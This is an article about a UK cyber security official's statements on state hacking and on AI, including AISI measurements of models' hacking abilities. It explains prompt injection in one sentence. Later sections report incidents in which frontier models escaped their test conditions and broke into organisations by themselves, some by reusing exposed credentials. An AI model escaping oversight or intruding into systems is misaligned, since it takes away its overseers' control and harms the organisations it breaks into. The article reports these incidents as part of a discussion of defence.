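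The router attacks of 2026 show why the advice matters more than the condemnation. The Record's *UK exposes Russian cyber unit hacking home routers to hijack internet traffic* explains that the attackers looked for small routers that accepted remote management commands with a default or weak password. They then changed the router's Domain Name System settings, which determine where a computer looks up a website's numerical address. Someone trying to reach their email provider could then be sent to a machine the attackers controlled, which collected their password or the digital token that keeps a user logged in. According to the NCSC advisory that Wired-Gov reprinted as *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations* (2026), the attackers were probably opportunistic at first, targeting many potential victims before concentrating on those of intelligence interest. The defences were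 ordinary measures such as installing updates and closing off remote management.

Chichester's statements vary little from case to case and use the NCSC's standard language. In 2020, 2025 and 2026 he asked organisations to "familiarise themselves" with the threat or the advice. In both 2024 statements he promised, in these or nearly the same words, that the UK or the NCSC would keep "calling out" such activity. When the NCSC warned about another FSB unit in July 2026, ITPro's *NCSC issues warning over Russian intelligence-backed threat group* quoted Jonathon Ellison, then still in charge of national resilience, urging vigilance in much the same way.

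The quotations also leave out the uncertainty. British intelligence analysts use "almost certain" for a probability of at least 95% and "highly likely" for roughly 80–90%. The UK government's *UK holds China state-affiliated organisations and individuals responsible for malicious cyber activity* calls it almost certain in the main text, but highly likely in the background notes, that APT31 scouted parliamentarians. The UK government's *UK exposes attempted Russian cyber interference in politics and democratic processes* has the same mismatch about whether Star Blizzard belongs to the FSB. Both versions express high confidence, so the mistake doesn't undermine either accusation, but readers can't determine the official probability from these releases.

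### What attribution is for

Chichester gave Computer Weekly several reasons for naming attackers, and dwelt on how it helps to communicate a threat. A warning about a router flaw is easy to ignore, but a company that hears Russia is using the flaw can consider whether Russia would want to target it. Attribution can also build coalitions and increase the political consequences of an attack. The March 2024 statement about China, for example, drew 16 statements of support from other governments and organisations. *China's UK election hack*, an academic commentary, treats the government's decision to name China so openly as a strategy agreed with allies to hold attackers to account.

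It is much more doubtful whether any of this deters states. In a 2019 speech published by NATO, Jens Stoltenberg, then its secretary general, argued that attribution was part of deterrence because attackers "must know that they will be exposed". His example was a Russian operation against the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. The Dutch authorities had foiled it with British help and made it public in October 2018. Exposure did not stop the unit responsible, Unit 26165, which the UK accused of targeting logistics firms in 2025 and hijacking routers in 2026.

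Chichester told Computer Weekly that he didn't think anybody believed attributions, indictments or sanctions "will ever prevent a state from doing this". Stoltenberg's speech suggests that some people had hoped for more. Exposure may still prevent some attacks, but nobody can count the operations a government decided against. Martin thinks attribution carries more weight when prosecutors charge named individuals, as the US did with two members of Star Blizzard in December 2023, though Russia is unlikely to hand them over.

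The stronger argument for attribution is that it helps defenders, but the evidence for this is also thin, because the NCSC hasn't published figures on how many organisations act on its advisories. Exposing Turla's methods did have an observable effect in 2018, because the group had to spend time replacing them. But Turla changed tactics quickly, so anyone relying on the NCSC's first report then needed the second.

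## What Chichester has said about AI and cyber attacks

Chichester has said much less in public about AI than about hostile states, and most of his comments on AI come from one speech in June 2026. His first firmly dated statement about AI is a quotation in a May 2025 press release. It follows the NCSC's official position so closely that it reveals little about his own views.

### The assessment of May 2025

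On 7 May 2025, the first day of that year's CYBERUK, the government minister Pat McFadden launched the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The centre's analysis team, NCSC Assessment, wrote the report, drawing on classified intelligence, academic work, public sources and industry knowledge. The report credits no individuals, so its judgements are the NCSC's. Chichester's incident teams presumably supplied some of the evidence.

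The analysts expected AI to help attackers use existing methods faster and more often, rather than give them new kinds of attack. They thought its most important use would be finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. When a software company announces a flaw and releases a fix, attackers race to exploit the flaw before customers install the update. The time between announcement and attack had already shrunk to days, and the analysts expected AI to shorten it further. They also warned that companies were connecting AI systems to their data and machinery, which gives attackers another way in. In a prompt injection attack, for example, the attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them.

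The report uses the same probability terms as the government's statements on state attacks. The government guide *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* gives the full scale.

| Term | Probability | What the NCSC judged, for the period to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI will make parts of an intrusion more effective, and many systems will fall behind the threat |
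| Highly likely | about 80–90% | More states and other groups will get AI tools for breaking into systems |
| Likely | about 55–75% | Technical developments will take analysts by surprise |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks that run from start to finish |
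| Remote chance | up to about 5% | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence |

"Realistic possibility" means slightly less likely than not, so the judgement about critical systems was milder than it sounds. It also applied only if defenders failed to respond.

The analysts' judgement that automated attacks would still need skilled people became outdated fastest. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* reported that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test conditions, reached the internet and broke into several organisations on their own. Most of that summer's break-ins by AI models used basic methods, so they may not count as the "advanced" attacks the analysts had in mind, but nobody was directing them. The NCSC has published a newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to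 2028.

Chichester's own contribution in May 2025 was three sentences in an NCSC press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, which Wired-Gov reprinted. He said AI was expanding attack surfaces, increasing the volume of threats and speeding up attackers' capabilities. He also called AI "a powerful opportunity" for resilience and economic growth, and told organisations to protect their AI systems "and their dependencies" and keep their defences up to date. Apart from the reference to growth, then a government priority, the quotation is close to a summary of the assessment, which gives almost the same advice in almost the same words.

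### Stolen data and a conference interview

In the NHS England podcast, from roughly the same period, Chichester said that states increasingly want personal data because AI lets them analyse huge amounts of it. The health service hopes to improve care by studying its records, and he said adversaries also see the value of that data.

This concerns what happens after a break-in, whereas most discussion of AI and cyber attacks is about how attackers get in. A hostile state that copied millions of records years ago may have lacked the staff to read them. If it kept the copy, better software makes those records more useful to it, and the victim can do nothing about it. The 2025 assessment supports part of this, since its analysts were almost certain that attackers were already using AI to process stolen data. Neither source gives an example involving British health records.

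On 22 April 2026 Chichester returned to the main stage at CYBERUK, in Glasgow, for a conversation with Geoff White, an investigative journalist who has written about North Korean hacking. The NCSC's *CYBERUK 2026 Brochure* (2026) called the session "In Conversation with Chich" and said it would cover how the threat had changed in ten years and how defenders could stay ahead. Conference Intel's *Threat Plenary* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists AI among the future challenges they discussed and links to a recording on YouTube. The summary quotes neither man and is too weak a source for their opinions, so the session adds little to what is known of Chichester's views on AI.

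### The keynote of June 2026

Six weeks later Chichester gave a keynote at Infosecurity Europe, a trade conference in London. According to Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe 2026* (2026), he said he had become less sceptical over the past year about how much AI matters to cyber security. He had called AI a transforming force in the press release before this change. The press release probably gave the NCSC's view and the keynote his own, though he could have believed both that AI was changing attacks and that people exaggerated the change.

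The coverage doesn't explain what changed his mind, but others in the field changed theirs too. Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, described a "step change" in about October 2025, when people in his field went from doubting AI to embracing it. He said attackers were building AI into their own operations at the same time. Witts (2026) noted in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* that, by the day of the keynote, researchers had used Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to defeat some of Apple's main security features. Google had also disrupted a campaign in which attackers used AI to help exploit a previously unknown flaw.

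Chichester was much less sure where all this would lead. After watching the field for more than three decades, he said "now is perhaps the first time I'm not sure 'where next?'", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. He described "maximum uncertainty" and thought it might be the calm before a storm.

AI was only one reason for this. He said states had built cyber operations into everything they do, from Russia's war in Ukraine to China's pressure on critics abroad. He agreed with Blaise Metreweli, by then head of MI6, that the UK was "between peace and war". Organisations were also connecting more systems than their defenders could track. Some software is now replaced within weeks or months, and some applications rewrite themselves. He asked how many people in the audience understood all their technology, from the applications down to the hardware. He found it lonely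 to be a technologist whose job was to slow things down.

Even so, Chichester called himself "a massive optimist", mainly because defenders could use frontier AI too. Government teams were using it to find vulnerabilities that would once have taken "weeks or months" to discover, and he thought AI would give many more organisations access to penetration testing and red teaming. "Attackers aren't omnipotent," he added. He also welcomed the government's growing willingness to use offensive operations to impose consequences on adversaries, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he expected to set strong standards.

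Chichester acknowledged that his audience had heard the NCSC call for urgent action before, and joked that this time he meant it. The joke recognised that people may not believe an agency that warns of danger every year when the danger really does increase. He advised organisations to start work without waiting for a clear forecast, since even imperfect preparation would make them "match fit".

### Why the advice should work

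Chichester wanted organisations to reduce their attack surface, deal with old and unofficial systems, control access better and rehearse for incidents. The NCSC gave much of this advice long before frontier AI. It is worth repeating because organisations can follow it without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

A smaller attack surface helps because attackers can use only the flaws they can reach. Chichester said an attacker will struggle to use a frontier model "if you can't get to the platform". Suppose a company's remote management page has an undiscovered flaw. Anyone with a capable model can keep probing the page while it is open to the internet, but if the company takes it off the internet, an attacker must first get into the network some other way. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* describes NCSC guidance that tells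 organisations to list their internet-facing systems and ask whether each one needs to face the internet.

Some systems, such as a shop's website, have to be reachable from the internet. In late October 2026 governments and companies rushed to install updates after AI helped to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The flaws could in theory let an attacker control a web server without a password, according to the Associated Press report *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (ABC News, 2026). Cutting the attack surface would have reduced the number of servers at risk, but the rest would still have needed the update quickly.

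Old systems are harder to patch because their makers may have stopped issuing updates, which leaves any newly found flaw open. That April, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly predicted that AI would expose obsolete technology that nobody can patch (Sky News, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, 2026). Chichester also mentioned "shadow IT", the equipment and services that staff set up without telling the IT department, which therefore can't update them. He suggested using AI-assisted testing here. It could find forgotten systems as well as flaws in known ones.

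Replacing an old system is the cleanest solution, but it can be slow and expensive. "We can't patch everything," Chichester said, and he expected system design to become more important as a result. For example, a hospital with a working scanner that runs an outdated version of Windows can put it on a separate part of the network and let it exchange data with only one or two other machines. The scanner is still vulnerable, but an intruder who gets into the hospital's email can't easily reach it.

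Chichester called identity "the root of everything going forward". An attacker with a working password doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, and the AI models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026 sometimes got in by reusing exposed credentials. He recommended tighter control over who can use what, along with "zero trust", in which a system checks every access request, even one from inside the network. Someone who steals an account can then reach only what that account is allowed to use, and has to pass another check to go further.

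As in the podcast, he was keenest on exercises, which he said he always names as the one thing an organisation should do. Exercises can speed up the response to a break-in, though they don't prevent one. If AI gives defenders hours where they once had days, a board that has already decided who can shut down the main sales system won't spend the first few hours arguing about it. Exercises also suit his uncertainty better than anything else on the list, because practice in making decisions is useful even in an attack that nobody predicted.

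### Can defenders keep their advantage?

Chichester cited the government's own success in finding flaws as a reason for optimism, which matters because skilled testers have always been scarce. But the coverage doesn't include how many flaws the government had found or fixed, and attackers' tools were improving at the same time.

The best measurements of that improvement come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates how long human experts would need for various hacking tasks, then uses those times to work out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to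 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold.

Two newer models then beat even the faster trend. AISI estimated that each of the six longest tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. The researchers limited how much text the models could process, so the results understate what the models could do.

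AISI also tested whether models could carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network. Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results damage Chichester's position less than they first appear to, because the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started inside them. His advice on attack surface concerns how intruders get in, which the simulation skips, and his advice on identity and design is meant to slow down an intruder who is already inside. The results do show what could happen to an organisation that ignores his advice. They are also out of date. In December 2026 Peter Haigh wrote on the NCSC's website of *A major step change in AI's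 offensive cyber capability* that altered the risk for every organisation.

The more serious challenge came from a colleague, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who argued in September 2026 that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons. An attack either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from, and defence often lacks one. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a mistaken defensive action can cut off staff or stop a business from trading. A person therefore has to approve the action and answer for it, which slows the defence down. Chismon thought nobody had yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to use.

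This objection doesn't refute Chichester's example, because searching your own systems for flaws is the part of defence that most resembles attack. An attempt to break in either works or fails, and the owner can test it on a copy of the system. Fixing the flaw is harder, because someone has to install the fix on a live system without breaking it. AI can greatly speed up the search and still leave many flaws waiting to be fixed. For the systems that Chichester says nobody can patch, the owner can only use the search results to decide what to isolate.

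Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, had argued a year earlier in Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025) that cyber attacks had caused plenty of harm but no catastrophe because three conditions kept a rough equilibrium. Systems that could kill people if they failed, such as air traffic control, tended to have fail-safes. The most dangerous tools belonged to the most capable states, which had reasons to avoid escalation. Code that could do harm could usually also do good that offset the harm. He thought AI put the last two conditions in doubt, and worried most about powerful tools reaching new groups.

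Martin was still optimistic. He thought that when attackers scan for flaws to exploit and defenders scan for flaws to fix, defenders should generally benefit more, but this assumes they can make the fixes. He was more persuasive when he argued that success depends on whether governments and markets push companies to invest in security. Jeremy Fleming, a former director of GCHQ, was broadly optimistic too, although an audience of security professionals he polled gave attackers the advantage. Chichester's optimism is therefore common among people who have run British cyber defence, but less common among the security professionals who have to install the updates.

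Later events support his advice more clearly than his optimism. In September 2026, attacks had still not risen to match the flood of software updates. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were using cheap AI models to run automated tools designed for red teaming. The technology that Chichester hoped would spread good testing had also spread attacks, and his guess about a calm before the storm looks sound. But none of the weaknesses involved was new, so organisations that had followed the familiar advice had already fixed many of them.

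### Horne, Whitehouse and AI that acts on its own

Horne has been more willing than Chichester to make forecasts. Launching the NCSC's annual review in November 2026, he warned that the UK would probably face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. He said leaders who had "got away with tech on the cheap" would have to explain empty shelves and power cuts. In the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief*, the NCSC left out the "probably" and described the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years. Chichester refused in June to predict what comes next, but that doesn't contradict Horne, who was speaking five months later, and both blame old technology. Horne was addressing the people who control budgets, and a date and a warning about empty shelves are more useful to them than an admission of uncertainty.

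Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, is closer to Chichester on the technical problem. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* covered his warning on 1 May 2026 that AI would uncover so many hidden flaws that organisations should prepare for a surge of urgent updates. He blamed the industry for putting short-term gains first, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. Later that month, in Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the “bugpocalypse”* (2026), he argued that faster patching would help only up to a point and that organisations also needed fewer internet-facing systems and better design. Chichester said much the same two weeks later. The discoveries that Chichester welcomed also add to the patch wave, since each flaw a government team finds in widely used software becomes an urgent update for everyone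 who runs it.

Whitehouse, unlike Chichester, has also discussed the danger of AI models themselves carrying out break-ins. After those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, he called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight of AI systems, because detecting a problem afterwards would be too late. AISI drew the broader lesson that a capable model can cause harm by exceeding its authority inside a laboratory, even without a malicious user.

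Chichester has made no known public remark about AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. He has instead expressed concern about criminals and states using AI to find flaws, speed up attacks or analyse stolen data. This may be because he gave his keynote before the summer's incidents and has made no known public statement on AI since. In his comment on becoming GCHQ's Tech Fellow in December, he mentioned only "the technology challenges ahead". Cancelling a password stops AI agents as well as criminals, so his advice on identity would still have helped against the models that reused exposed credentials.
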